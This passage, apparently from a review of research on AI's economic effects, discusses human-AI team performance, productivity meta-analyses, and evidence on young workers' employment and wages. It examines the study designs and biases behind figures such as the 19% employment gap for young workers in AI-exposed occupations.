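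Two of the older experiments show why testing AI alone matters when measuring what people and AI achieve together. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% of the time with AI, a gain of 14 percentage points. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, so adding people lowered its accuracy. In the other experiment, people identifying birds in photographs were right 81% of the time alone and 90% of the time with AI, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time. The gain over people alone was smaller, at 9 points, but people and AI together were more accurate than either alone.

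In the 2024 data, the combination beat both the person and the AI by 0.46 when people were better at the task, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that this is because a person made the final decision in nearly all of these experiments, and people who are better than the AI at a task may also be better at judging when to trust it.

AI also improves people's performance most when it is better at the task than they are, in both the old and new data. A large gain from AI assistance can therefore be a sign that the person is adding little. Neither the 397 experiments in AutoAnalysis that didn't test AI alone nor Coupé and Wu's 17% shows whether a gain came from real teamwork or mostly from the AI. Comparing assisted people with people alone is enough only for an employer who must keep a person in charge for legal or safety reasons.

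The −0.35 may be somewhat too negative. Analysts pick the better of the person and the AI after seeing their scores, and the higher score is often partly due to luck. Suppose people alone, AI alone and the two together would all score 50 in the long run, and each measured score has a standard error of 3 points. The higher of the first two will average about 51.7, so the combination will seem 1.7 points worse when it is just as good. This bias matters most when the person and the AI are closely matched, and it probably can't explain the whole deficit. Outliers also account for some of the deficit, which shrank to 0.20 but remained significant when Vaccaro and colleagues removed the eight most unusual experiments.

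Vaccaro and colleagues also note that researchers who test AI alone may study different tasks from those who don't, partly because such a test is possible only if the AI can do the whole task. The deficit may therefore not apply to the other 397 experiments. The comparison with people alone shows larger effects in smaller experiments, which may indicate publication bias. Trim-and-fill found no missing studies, but Vaccaro and colleagues say this can't fully settle whether there is bias. They also warn that putting speed, accuracy and creativity on one scale doesn't make them equally valuable, and that the experiments don't measure long-term effects on skills or organizations.

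Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, but Vaccaro and colleagues treat this finding as exploratory. They tested many characteristics one at a time, and experiments that divide the work may also differ from the rest in other ways.

### What the average describes

When *I*² is close to 100%, τ² is much larger than most of the squared standard errors, and a random-effects model gives most studies nearly equal weight. The average then depends largely on which settings researchers happened to study. Of the 16 productivity results that Maier and colleagues pooled, seven come from laboratories, four from companies and five from open-source projects. If twelve had come from laboratories and two from each of the other settings, with the same average effect in each setting, the overall average would be about 0.57. With four from laboratories and six from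 each of the others, it would be about 0.26.

The confidence interval of 0.09 to 0.58 shows only the uncertainty about the average effect, although Maier and colleagues describe it as the expected range of true effects. True effects vary much more. The τ² of 0.22 means that they typically lie about 0.47 from the mean. If they follow a bell curve, the effect in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from −0.6 to 1.3, and AI would make programmers less productive in about a quarter of settings. A software company that reads only the confidence interval might think that a gain is nearly certain.

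An average can also describe a situation that rarely occurs. The −0.23 in the 2024 meta-analysis lies between a gain of 0.46 where people were better at the task than the AI and a loss of 0.54 where the AI was better. The figure for the relevant case is more useful to a manager who knows which one does the job better.

The pooled figures are still a reasonable first guess about a workplace nobody has studied, provided it resembles the ones in the sample, but forecasters need an average over all the hours people work. Thirteen of the 41 studies behind Coupé and Wu's percentages are about coding, a far larger share than programmers make up of the workforce. A better weighting formula can't fix that, because it still averages over studies rather than hours worked. Somebody would have to estimate the effect separately for each kind of work and weight it by the time people spend on it.

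## Employment: what is counted and what the reviews conclude

A gain in output per hour doesn't show what will happen to jobs. If AI raised a firm's output per hour by 16.7%, Coupé and Wu's pooled estimate, and the firm sold no more than before, it would need about 14% fewer hours of work. If lower prices brought in 16.7% more orders, it would need the same number of hours as before. So researchers have to measure employment directly, and their findings depend a good deal on what they count.

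### Seven ways to count jobs

| What researchers count | What it is good for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll headcount | Monthly figures by age and job title | Firms that don't use the payroll company, freelancers |
| National registers | Nearly everyone with a legal job | The most recent months, and who uses AI |
| Household surveys | The whole population, including the unemployed | Changes in small groups, which get lost in noise |
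| Online professional profiles | Careers at named employers | Most manual workers, people who don't update their profiles |
| Job advertisements | An early sign of hiring plans | Whether anyone got the job |
| Freelance contracts | Fast changes in demand for single tasks | Employees |
| Managers' own attributions | A direct answer about AI | Effects that managers don't notice or prefer not to admit |

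Suppose a company has 100 employees, ten of whom leave each year, and it advertises ten jobs to replace them. If it stops hiring, its job advertisements fall by 100% at once, its headcount falls by 10% over the year, and its layoffs stay at zero. Three researchers studying this company could therefore report a collapse, a modest decline or no change, depending on which of these they measured.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the most discussed study in this literature, counts people on payrolls using records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ over 26 million Americans. The sample holds 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, all at firms that appear in the data every month from January 2021 to June 2026. It is large enough to follow 22-to-25-year-olds in particular occupations, which the monthly government survey is too small to do reliably.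 But it leaves out firms that opened or closed during the period, and it contains few very small ones. About 30% of the records had no job title, so the team filled in what it could from the same worker's other months.

Job advertisements change sooner than payrolls, but employers don't always intend to fill the jobs they advertise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research by Wiles and Horton suggesting that generative AI itself leads employers to post more jobs that they are less intent on filling.

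Asking managers seems the most direct way to find out whether AI has changed employment. In the four-country survey of executives that found 70% of firms using AI, more than 80% reported that AI had affected neither employment nor productivity at their firm over the past three years, according to the ILO. Carbonara and Santarelli cite an American survey in which only 5% of firms reported any change in employment due to AI, while over 27% said it had replaced particular tasks. Managers know what they decided but may not know why orders fell, so a translation agency whose clients have switched to chatbots may report only weak demand. A manager who had to cut costs anyway may prefer to attribute job cuts to AI.

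### Comparing two changes

Most of these studies use a difference-in-differences comparison, the usual method of quasi-experiments: the change in a more affected group minus the change in a less affected one. The payroll data provide an example. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked occupations by the β exposure score and divided them into fifths. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. With both groups set to 100 at the start, the calculation looks like this:

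| Workers aged 22 to 25 | November 2022 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| More exposed occupations | 100 | 89 | −11 |
| Less exposed occupations | 100 | 110 | +10 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −21 |

The more exposed group stands at 89, which is 19% below the 110 it would have reached had it kept pace. The 19% gap is the study's headline figure.

The key assumption is that employment in the two groups would have moved in parallel without AI, and nobody can observe whether it would have. If employers had hired too many office workers during the pandemic, young employment in exposed occupations might have dropped to 95 even without AI. The right benchmark would then be 95 instead of 110, and the shortfall due to AI would be about 6%.

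The comparison can also count the same person twice. Suppose each group starts at 100, and five people who would have taken an exposed job take a less exposed one instead. The first group falls to 95 and the second rises to 105, a gap of ten points, yet nobody is out of work. Something like this may have happened in the payroll data, where total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by only 1.9% because growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the decline. The 19% therefore measures how far young people's employment in exposed occupations has fallen behind their employment in less exposed ones, not the share of young office workers AI put out of a job.

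### The gap for young Americans

Young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations did about 18 percentage points worse than those in the least exposed fifth. For workers over 30, the differences were small and mostly indistinguishable from zero.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find that the gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people, not from firms letting more of them go. After 2022, workers of all ages left or lost their jobs less often, and among young workers the drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. But they cite a study of California unemployment insurance claims that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

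The way people use AI also seems to matter for employment. The team used Anthropic's classification of Claude conversations as automation or augmentation to calculate the share of each in every occupation. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds grew about 10 points less where the automation share was one standard deviation higher, and this association weakened steadily with age. Augmentation had no clear association with young workers' employment and a small positive one for workers over 40. Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider this their most direct evidence on how AI might be causing the decline, and it is hard to see why a general slump would produce the same pattern.

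Reviews usually quote another figure. The ILO, for instance, gives a relative decline of 16%, which comes from an earlier version of the paper by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025). A version with data to July 2025 gave 13%. Both figures come from a regression that adjusts for what was happening at each firm, while the 19% in the table is a simple comparison, so the three can't be read as one worsening series. By the simple measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and has widened by four percentage points since then.

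The adjustment compares more and less exposed workers inside the same firm in the same month. If a bank cuts all its young staff by a tenth, the regression attributes that to a shock at the bank, and only a deeper cut in the exposed jobs counts as a gap. This is a sensible way to remove shocks that hit whole firms, but the estimates have proved fragile.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues later extended the data and improved how they match job titles to occupations. Under the original rules for including firms, the decline in the most exposed fifth shrank from about 11% to about 5% and was no longer statistically significant. The decline in the second most exposed fifth held up, at about 12%. Looser rules, which include more firms, give significant declines of about 7% in the most exposed fifth and 11% in the second. The larger decline is therefore not where exposure is highest, which counts slightly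 against an AI explanation, though exposure scores are probably too noisy for this to be strong evidence. A review that still quotes 16% is using the kind of estimate that has held up least well.

### Interest rates and ageing

The best-known objection concerns timing. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) examined 238 million American job advertisements and found that those for the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022. This was more than six months before ChatGPT's release, but the Federal Reserve had just started its fastest series of interest rate rises in forty years. Iscenko and Curto Millet, who both work at Google, argue that higher rates are the more likely cause of the decline, because exposed occupations cluster in industries such as information and finance that are sensitive to the cost of capital.

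They add that firms couldn't have replaced people so quickly. Almost half of the fall in young employment among software engineers and customer-service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI had only begun letting other companies build ChatGPT into their software that March, and it didn't launch a version for large businesses until August. In Census figures from late 2023, fewer than 10% of large firms planned to use AI within six months. The Census question used then covered only AI used to produce goods or services, so it missed a lot of business use, but doubling the figures would hardly change the argument.

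Iscenko and Curto Millet also show how a hiring freeze that applies equally to all ages can look like a decline in employment only among the young. If an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and employers stop all hiring for a year but lay nobody off, the 22-year-olds turn 23 and nobody replaces them. The group aged 22 to 25 then has workers at only three ages instead of four, so it shrinks by 25%. Older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues move up into them. Consistent with a freeze across all ages, advertisements for junior and senior posts in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel.

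This makes the finding that older workers are fine somewhat less telling, since any sharp fall in hiring would leave them fine. But the arithmetic doesn't explain why hiring fell more in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that firms have cut hiring of exposed young workers beyond the rate at which they would normally replace them. They also find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, where people start work younger.

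*Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses estimates by Zens and colleagues of how strongly each occupation reacts to monetary policy, and finds that AI-exposed occupations are on average less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive but has little exposure to AI. In the 2026 version of the main paper, controlling for this sensitivity leaves the 18-point gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations unchanged.

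Iscenko and Curto Millet cite the same research by Zens and colleagues to support the opposite view, because it found that monetary shocks hit workers in easily automated tasks especially hard. That research dates from 2020, so "easily automated" probably doesn't mean easy for a chatbot to do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the sensitivity estimates come from before 2020 and mainly reflect industries that produce goods. They may be a poor guide to how a software company reacted in 2022.

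A better argument against interest rates as the cause is that young workers in AI-exposed jobs kept falling further behind after rates stopped rising and later came down. The gap was still growing in June 2026, when the effect of a temporary shock should have faded.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues concede part of the timing objection. When they adjust for firms, the decline becomes notable only in 2024, and they accept that other factors probably explain at least some of the earlier fall. A 2024 start fits the pace at which companies adopted AI much better, but it depends on the firm-adjusted estimates, which have since weakened.

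### Was the decline already under way?

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) raises a related problem that would remain even if interest rates played no role. If exposed occupations were already deteriorating, they were not on the same trend as less exposed ones, so comparing the two groups can't isolate the effect of AI.

The payroll data do show such a movement. In the first months of the pandemic, young workers in the most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on those in the least exposed, presumably because office staff could work from home. They had lost that gain by November 2022 and have lost about 17 more points since. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the end of a pandemic boom should only have returned the groups to where they started.

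That is reasonable, but by the same figures, the decline didn't speed up after ChatGPT's release. The loss was 13 points between mid-2020 and November 2022, a little over five points a year, and 17 points between then and June 2026, a little under five a year. Someone who saw the chart without ChatGPT's release date would have trouble telling when a new cause had arrived. AI may have started driving the decline just as the pandemic correction ended, or a slower change in office work may have caused the decline in both periods.

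Job advertisements and payrolls also diverged in 2020. Iscenko and Curto Millet find that advertisements for exposed occupations fell more than others early that year, and they take this as a sign that any downturn hurts such jobs. Yet payroll employment in the same kind of occupation was rising relative to others. Both can be true if firms stopped advertising office jobs but kept their existing office staff.

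### Education, remote work and national surveys

Education makes the most difference of the controls that Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried. When they control for the share of graduates in each occupation, the 18-point gap shrinks to 9 points and is only marginally significant. In the larger sample of firms, which goes back only to 2021, the gap drops from 19 points to 6 and is not significant.

How to interpret this depends on what the graduate share is a proxy for. If something else hurt graduates, such as poorer schooling during the pandemic, the smaller figure is closer to AI's effect. If AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as the ends of a range, which seems right. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, so there is little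 overlap to help separate the two explanations.

Remote work may also explain the decline in junior hiring, since junior staff may be harder to train at a distance. Lambert and Schindler, using online profiles and job advertisements, found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring largely disappears once they account for working from home. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran nearly the same regression on payroll data and found that the link with AI grew stronger while the link with remote work faded. By 2025, one standard deviation more AI exposure was associated with a junior share of new hires 1.52 percentage points lower, relative to 2019. However, the difference was already 0.64 points in 2022, when ChatGPT was available for only the last month of the year.

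The two studies also define "junior" differently, one by a seniority code and the other by age. Even so, the result is uncomfortable for reviewers because it suggests that the choice between profile and payroll data can determine which explanation the evidence supports.

National surveys show a much smaller gap than ADP's records. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed by 13.2 points in the payroll data, but by only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government household survey. The survey's confidence interval runs from a loss of 5.5 points to a gain of 1.1, which includes zero but excludes a gap as large as the one in the payroll data.

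The difference between the two sources varies by industry. They agree closely in professional services, information and finance, at 23 points in the payroll data and 21 in the survey. In education, health and public administration, the payroll data show a loss of 7 points and the survey shows a gain of 25. Part of this may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weights its respondents, since the overall gap in the survey doubles to 4.7 points when the team counts respondents without weighting them. Another possible reason is that young people who once would have joined a bank or a software firm now work in schools and hospitals, many of them outside ADP's sample.

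Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, use the government's monthly household survey to study unemployment in June, July and August 2026. They chose summer because new graduates look for work then, and 2026 because it might be the first year with enough AI in workplaces to matter. Unemployment among recent graduates didn't jump compared with earlier summers, and it didn't rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. The official count leaves out discouraged graduates who have stopped looking for work. Including those who said they wanted a job made the unemployment rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate didn't rise significantly in 2026 either.

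An unemployment rate and a headcount in exposed occupations measure different things. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but now works as a hospital administrator counts as employed in the unemployment rate, but as a lost worker in the exposed-occupation headcount.

### Denmark, Britain and the rest of Europe

The strongest evidence against an effect so far comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard use national registers to compare workers and workplaces that have adopted AI chatbots with those that haven't. According to the ILO, they find essentially no effect on earnings, hours or net job creation through 2024. Iscenko and Curto Millet add that early-career employment fell in Denmark too, but that the comparison gave no sign that AI was the reason.

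A register covers the whole workforce, so an unrepresentative sample of firms can't explain these results. The comparison is also closer to what people usually mean by the effect of AI, because it uses actual adoption rather than a score for what AI could do. Still, the Danish and American findings may not conflict, for two reasons. The Danish data end in 2024, which is when the firm-adjusted American estimates first show a notable decline. And a comparison of adopters with non-adopters can't detect an effect that reaches both. If one accounting firm buys chatbots and another stops recruiting trainees because it expects to buy them next year, the firm without AI is the one that cuts jobs, and the comparison would make AI look good for employment.

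Firms that adopt AI also differ from other firms in other respects. Firms that are doing well may find it easier to experiment with new tools, and their growth could hide job losses due to AI. Studies based on exposure to AI avoid that problem, but their estimates include the effects of anything else that changes office work. Neither design is better in every respect, and it would help to have both for the same country and years.

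In Britain, Klein Teeselink finds that firms with high exposure to AI cut junior positions. The ILO calls this potentially the strongest evidence for effects beyond freelancing, but notes that the data come from LinkedIn, where professionals are overrepresented, and that the 30-month window makes it hard to rule out other shocks. Bagnoli (2026) compares the United States with the European Union and finds declines of similar size in exposed occupations after controlling for shocks to individual firms. The declines accompany changes in entry-level jobs in Europe and are concentrated in a few large, highly exposed groups of occupations in the United States.

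The table sets the main results side by side.

| Study | What it counts | Who is compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | US payroll jobs to June 2026 | Workers aged 22–25 in more and less exposed occupations | 19% shortfall |
| Iscenko and Curto Millet | US job advertisements to August 2025 | Junior and senior posts in exposed occupations | Parallel falls since spring 2022 |
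| Fairlie and Wu | US unemployment, summer 2026 | Recent graduates, older graduates, young non-graduates | No significant rise |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish registers through 2024 | Adopters and non-adopters | About zero |
| Klein Teeselink | UK LinkedIn profiles over 30 months | More and less exposed firms | Fewer junior positions |

### Freelance platforms

Evidence that AI replaces people is clearest on platforms where clients hire freelancers for single jobs. The ILO's brief cites several studies that found falling demand for routine writing and translation after generative AI spread. Demirci and colleagues also report falling demand for software and web development, mostly for simpler work. Teutloff and colleagues found that demand grew for skills such as machine learning but fell for inexperienced freelancers in tasks that AI can do.

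It makes sense that effects would appear here first. A client who needs a product description can immediately try a chatbot instead of posting the job. An employer with a staff writer has a contract to honor and other work for the writer to do, and may have nobody else who knows the products.

For the same reasons, these findings are weak evidence about ordinary employment. A company that stops buying translations from a freelancer may have an employee correct a chatbot's translations instead. The freelancer loses work, the employee takes on more, and the company's headcount stays the same.

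Second-hand accounts of this research can misstate how a study was done. Carbonara and Santarelli describe one freelance study as a randomized field experiment on how ChatGPT's release affected hiring, but no platform study could have randomized the release, because OpenAI made ChatGPT available to everyone at once. Any comparison of jobs before and after the release depends on the same parallel-trends assumption as the payroll study. A reader who trusts the description would therefore give the freelance study too much weight.

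### The average over 19 studies

*Assessing the impact of AI on the labor market*, a meta-analysis by Carbonara, Santarelli and Tripathi, combines 371 estimates from 19 studies. The studies measure employment, wages, vacancies, productivity and the demand for skills in different units, so the team converted every estimate into a partial correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. Coupé and Wu calculated the same measure before converting it to Fisher's *Z*.

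Partial correlations make it possible to pool a study of job numbers in regions with a study of vacancies at firms, but the pooled result no longer shows how many jobs are gained or lost. A partial correlation of −0.1 could mean 1% fewer jobs in one study and 10% fewer in another.

The team tested for publication bias with PET, the straight-line test that Coupé and Wu also ran. Neither the slope, which measures bias, nor the intercept, which estimates the effect after correcting for bias, was significantly different from zero, and a nonlinear version of the test gave the same result. The meta-analysis therefore found no significant average effect of AI and no sign that journals had favored results in one direction. Carbonara and Santarelli, two of its three authors, report that the null result holds for employment in particular and across methods and periods.

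They infer from the even spread of positive and negative estimates that the literature is fairly balanced. That may be true, but the test can detect only asymmetry. If journals favored large job losses and large job gains equally and rejected results near zero, the published estimates would still be symmetric and the test would miss the bias. With 19 studies, it could easily miss a one-sided bias too.

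A study's findings depended partly on its method, its measure of AI and features of its publication. A more serious limit is that the data mainly cover the years before ChatGPT and stop in 2023, whereas the gap in the payroll data, after the firm adjustment, only opened in 2024. So the null average result can't settle the argument about young workers.

Research on industrial robots, an older and better-studied technology, offers a comparison. Guarascio and colleagues collected 644 estimates of robots' effect on employment from 33 studies and found publication bias towards negative results. Correcting for it moves the average estimate closer to zero. Carbonara and Santarelli note in their summary that low- and medium-skilled workers bore the losses, while high-skilled workers were largely unaffected or even gained. Generative AI reaches office work that robots did not affect, so the robot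 results are a poor guide to which workers will lose out. But they show that a literature can exaggerate job losses for years before anyone tests it for bias.

### What the reviewers conclude, and what an average can hide

Recent reviews reach similar conclusions. The ILO sees little evidence of large-scale job losses and describes an emerging consensus that robust evidence for them is limited. It discounts the American payroll result, citing timing and interest rates, but does not discuss the reply that Brynjolfsson and colleagues had published three months earlier. Federal Reserve staff (Carollo and colleagues) call the effects on the labor market so far "small and somewhat mixed". They accept that AI is having some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, and expect most of the transition to come later.

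The Yale Budget Lab, which regularly tracks American employment data, published its latest analysis on October 14, 2026. It found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, and no clear shift in the mix of occupations with AI's arrival, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

Brynjolfsson and colleagues agree on total employment. *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), their summary of the latest revision, lists the absence of economy-wide job losses first among its six findings. They decline to call the gap for young workers a causal effect of AI.

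The two findings are compatible because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the payroll sample, and only about 57% of them started out in the more exposed occupations. If employment among those exposed young workers falls by 11%, total employment drops by at most 0.6% (10% × 57% × 11%) over three and a half years. Ordinary economic fluctuations would easily hide a drop that small, so a tracker of national totals would probably show no effect even if AI had caused the whole decline.

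Growth among older workers can completely hide a fall in employment among young workers. If 8% of the people in exposed occupations are under 26, and their number falls by 11% while the number of older workers grows by 5%, total employment in those occupations rises by 3.7%. The payroll records show a similar rise of about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, a little less than the 6% for the whole sample. Employment among workers aged 35 to 49 in the more exposed occupations grew by about 10%.

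Gains in some occupations also offset losses in others. Even among the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, about 30% employed more young people in June 2026 than when ChatGPT came out, compared with about 60% of the least exposed fifth. A young person choosing a career would miss the losses in an average over occupations, as would a university deciding how many programmers to train if it looked at an average over ages.

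## Wages and pay gaps: the least studied outcome

AI could change what jobs pay without changing how many there are. Pay appears to be the least studied of the three main outcomes, though the reviews' counts only partly support this.

Researchers have studied generative AI's effects on pay less than its effects on productivity. Coupé and Wu found 45 papers on productivity at work. The 19 studies in *Assessing the impact of AI on the labor market* treat pay as one outcome among several. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues included "wages" in their search terms but organized the evidence on actual effects around productivity, the replacement of workers and the reorganization of work. These counts don't show whether pay has been studied less than employment.

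Wages are not the least studied outcome in research on industrial robots, an older subject than AI. The journal version of Guarascio and colleagues' meta-analysis includes only 19 studies on wages, compared with 33 on employment, but the 19 are a subset of the 33, so papers that looked only at wages are missing. Reviewers who searched directly for wage studies found far more. *Do Robots Decrease Humans' Wages?* (Logchies, Coupé and Reed, 2024) covers 2,586 estimates from 52 studies, and a later meta-analysis, *Robots and wages* (2025), covers 2,468 estimates from 55 papers. For comparison, *Do robots boost productivity?* (Schneider, 2025) covers more than 1,800 estimates from 85 studies. A low count of wage studies may therefore just reflect what the reviewers were looking for.

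### Six quantities that pass for wages

Researchers report at least six different quantities as wage effects. Each can change even if no employer or client pays anyone a different rate for the same work.

| Quantity | How it can change while all rates of pay stay the same |
|---|---|
| Average hourly pay | Low-paid people drop out of the sample |
| Annual earnings | People work more or fewer hours |
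| Advertised pay | Employers advertise more senior posts |
| Freelance income | Clients hand out fewer assignments |
| Premium for AI skills | High-paying firms start asking for AI skills |
| Pay gap within a firm | The firm outsources its lowest-paid jobs |

Carbonara and Santarelli report that Teutloff and colleagues found a 7–20% drop in the earnings of freelance writers and translators after ChatGPT's release. They describe this as direct wage erosion, but earnings could also have fallen because freelancers got fewer jobs at the same rates. They also call the drop sustained, although the period they mention is only five months.

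A fall in the average hourly rate wouldn't prove that individual workers were charging less. In related research, Stephany and Teutloff found that demand shifted from high-wage to low-wage countries. If a client stops hiring a translator who charges $40 an hour and hires one abroad who charges $15, the average rate falls even though neither translator has changed their price.

### The premium for AI specialists

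The best-documented pay result concerns people who build AI. *Are Artificial Intelligence (AI) Skills a Reward or a Gamble?* (Pouliakas, Santangelo and Dupire, 2025) uses a spring 2021 survey of 46,213 employees in 29 European countries. It counts people as AI programmers if they had written code in the previous month using methods such as machine learning, and compares their hourly take-home pay with that of other programmers and of non-programmers who had at least finished upper secondary school.

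AI programmers earned 4–8% more than other programmers and 12–24% more than non-programmers. The high figures adjust for little more than age, gender and education, while the low ones also adjust for occupation, industry, the skills the job demands and performance-related pay. Pouliakas and colleagues prefer the estimates with fewer controls, because AI skills may raise pay partly by helping people get more demanding jobs.

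Carbonara and Santarelli give the premium over other programmers as 16%. In the discussion paper, 16.3% is the figure for Spain alone, though they cite a later journal version, in which the estimate may have changed. The country comparison is also a poor guide to a typical premium because it includes only countries where the premium was statistically significant, which tends to leave out small premiums.

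The survey may overcount AI programmers. They make up 7.9% of the workers in the sample with at least upper secondary education, but only 1.5% of those interviewed by telephone. An OECD estimate puts the AI workforce at 0.34% of employment. Nearly 6% of the survey's AI programmers work in elementary occupations, a category that includes cleaners and laborers, so some respondents probably misunderstood the question. If so, the true premium for AI developers may be higher than the survey estimate.

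According to a review in IZA World of Labor, American job advertisements from 2010 to 2019 that asked for AI skills offered 11% more pay than other advertisements from the same firm, but only 5% more than others with the same job title. The smaller premium within job titles makes sense, because a bank's machine learning engineers would earn more than its tellers even if AI skills carried no premium. The consultancy PwC puts the premium at 62%, according to Employee Experience Magazine's *The AI wage premium hit 62%*. A figure that large probably reflects differences in occupation and seniority as well as AI skills.

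These premiums don't show what AI does to everyone else's pay. A premium is a ratio, so it can grow because other people earn less. If AI specialists earn $55 an hour and comparable workers earn $50, the premium is 10%. If AI then reduces demand for the other workers and their pay falls to $46, the premium rises to about 20%, even though the specialists still earn $55. Something similar may have happened in India, where Copestake and colleagues found that growing demand for AI skills came with less hiring for other jobs and a wider spread of wages.

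A premium can also come from scarcity. In the European survey, women who programmed with AI earned 11% more than other female programmers, while the premium for men was 4%. Pouliakas and colleagues suggest that the premium is larger for women because fewer of them have these skills. A scarcity premium should shrink as more people acquire the skills. The survey took place more than a year before ChatGPT came out and deliberately left out people who only use AI tools, who now far outnumber those who program with AI.

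### Local AI hiring and ordinary pay in China

Fang, Lin and Liu (2026), in *AI and Labor Market Outcomes*, come closer to measuring AI's effect on other people's pay. They used 73 keywords to find 1.6 million Chinese job advertisements for AI work, and counted them by city and year. They then matched the counts to 6,905 observations of wage earners in a national household survey, which recorded annual after-tax wages in 2016, 2018, 2020 and 2022. Their model compares changes within cities over time and controls for personal characteristics, working hours and local economic conditions.

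Wages were about 0.2–0.3% higher for each additional 1,000 AI job advertisements in a city. The average respondent lived in a city with 4,138, so local AI hiring would account for around 1% of that person's pay, or about 400 to 600 yuan a year.

Fang, Lin and Liu find that the whole gain in pay went to women, with no measurable effect on men's pay. The women's gains were mainly in clerical, service and production jobs, where they argue AI complements work that depends on dealing with people. Their abstract puts the effect at 0.5–0.7% per unit, but their introduction gives 0.5–3%. One possible reason for the difference is that they also measured AI demand by the number of firms advertising. The average city had only 919 such firms, so adding 1,000 firms is a much larger change than adding 1,000 advertisements.

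This result has other limitations. A thriving city may both hire AI engineers and pay everyone more, and controls for local conditions can only partly rule that out. Advertisements also became a worse measure of AI over time. Their number fell sharply around 2020 and had not returned to its peak by 2024, while firms increasingly built AI into existing jobs without advertising for specialists. The survey data end in 2022, so they provide almost no evidence about chatbots.

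The sample also includes only people with paid jobs outside farming. If AI had put low-paid workers out of a job, they would have dropped out of the data and average pay among the rest would have risen. Fang, Lin and Liu acknowledge that they measure only changes in pay among those still employed.

Higher productivity doesn't guarantee higher pay. The effect on pay, like the effect on jobs, depends on demand for the extra output, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Fang, Lin and Liu cite research by Damioli, Van Roy and Vertesy that found AI raised productivity in small and medium-sized European firms, but little of the gain went into wages. The Danish registers also show essentially no effect on earnings.

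### Executives and employees

Other studies measure pay gaps inside firms. Yuan, Sun and Chen (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence affect firms' inner wage gap?*, studied companies listed on China's stock exchanges from 2011 to 2019 and found that AI narrowed the gap. Carbonara and Santarelli describe the firms as manufacturers and the gap as the ratio of executives' pay to employees' pay. The effect was stronger in firms with more skilled workers and in firms whose managers had less power.

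Yuan and colleagues measured AI with data on industrial robots. A welding robot and a chatbot affect different employees, so their study is evidence about robots, even though Carbonara and Santarelli discuss it in a survey of generative AI.

Two Chinese studies that use other measures also find a narrower pay gap within firms. *Artificial Intelligence, Skill Stripping and the Income Gap in Firms* (a rough translation of the title) uses recruitment data and the text of annual reports, and finds that employees' average pay rises with AI while managers' pay barely changes. *How Can Artificial Intelligence Narrow Intra-Firm Pay Gap?* is a quasi-experiment based on the creation of government AI pilot zones, covering 2015 to 2023. The likely reasons it gives for the narrower gap include managers being paid less for taking risks.

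The pattern may not hold elsewhere. Alderucci and colleagues, whom Fang, Lin and Liu cite, found that American firms had a wider spread of wages after patenting AI inventions. Domini and colleagues, whom Carbonara and Santarelli cite, found that investment in automation and AI slightly raised average wages but didn't significantly change inequality within firms. The spread of wages among all employees also differs from the gap between executives and everyone else. Large raises for AI engineers can widen that spread while narrowing the gap with executives.

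### A higher average without a single raise

Suppose a firm has a director on $400,000, six senior employees on $100,000 each and four juniors on $50,000 each. Two juniors leave for other jobs, and the firm uses AI instead of hiring replacements. Everyone else's pay stays the same.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Employees, excluding the director | 10 | 8 |
| Total pay of employees | $800,000 | $700,000 |
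| Average pay of employees | $80,000 | $87,500 |
| Director's pay as a multiple of the average | 5.0 | 4.6 |

When a firm hires fewer juniors, average pay can rise even though nobody gets a raise. For example, the firm might spend 12.5% less on its employees while their average pay rises by 9% and the gap between them and the director narrows. The Chinese finding that employees' average pay rose while managers' pay hardly changed could come from real raises or from this kind of change in who works at the firm. Researchers can separate the two by following the same people over time, but this leaves out the juniors who were never hired.

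A change in the mix of workers can also hide a fall in pay. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), by the American investment firm Apollo, compares occupations that score at least 0.5 on a measure of actual AI use from the Anthropic Economic Index with occupations that score lower, before and after ChatGPT's release. Across 321 occupations, real wage growth was about 6.7% slower in those that use AI more, according to Employee Experience Magazine. If firms in those occupations hired fewer juniors, that alone would have raised average pay, so the slowdown for a given worker could be larger than 6.7%.

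That doesn't show AI is the cause. High interest rates and remote work complicate comparisons of pay as well as employment, and Equitable Growth adds outsourcing as another complication.

### Contracts and bargaining

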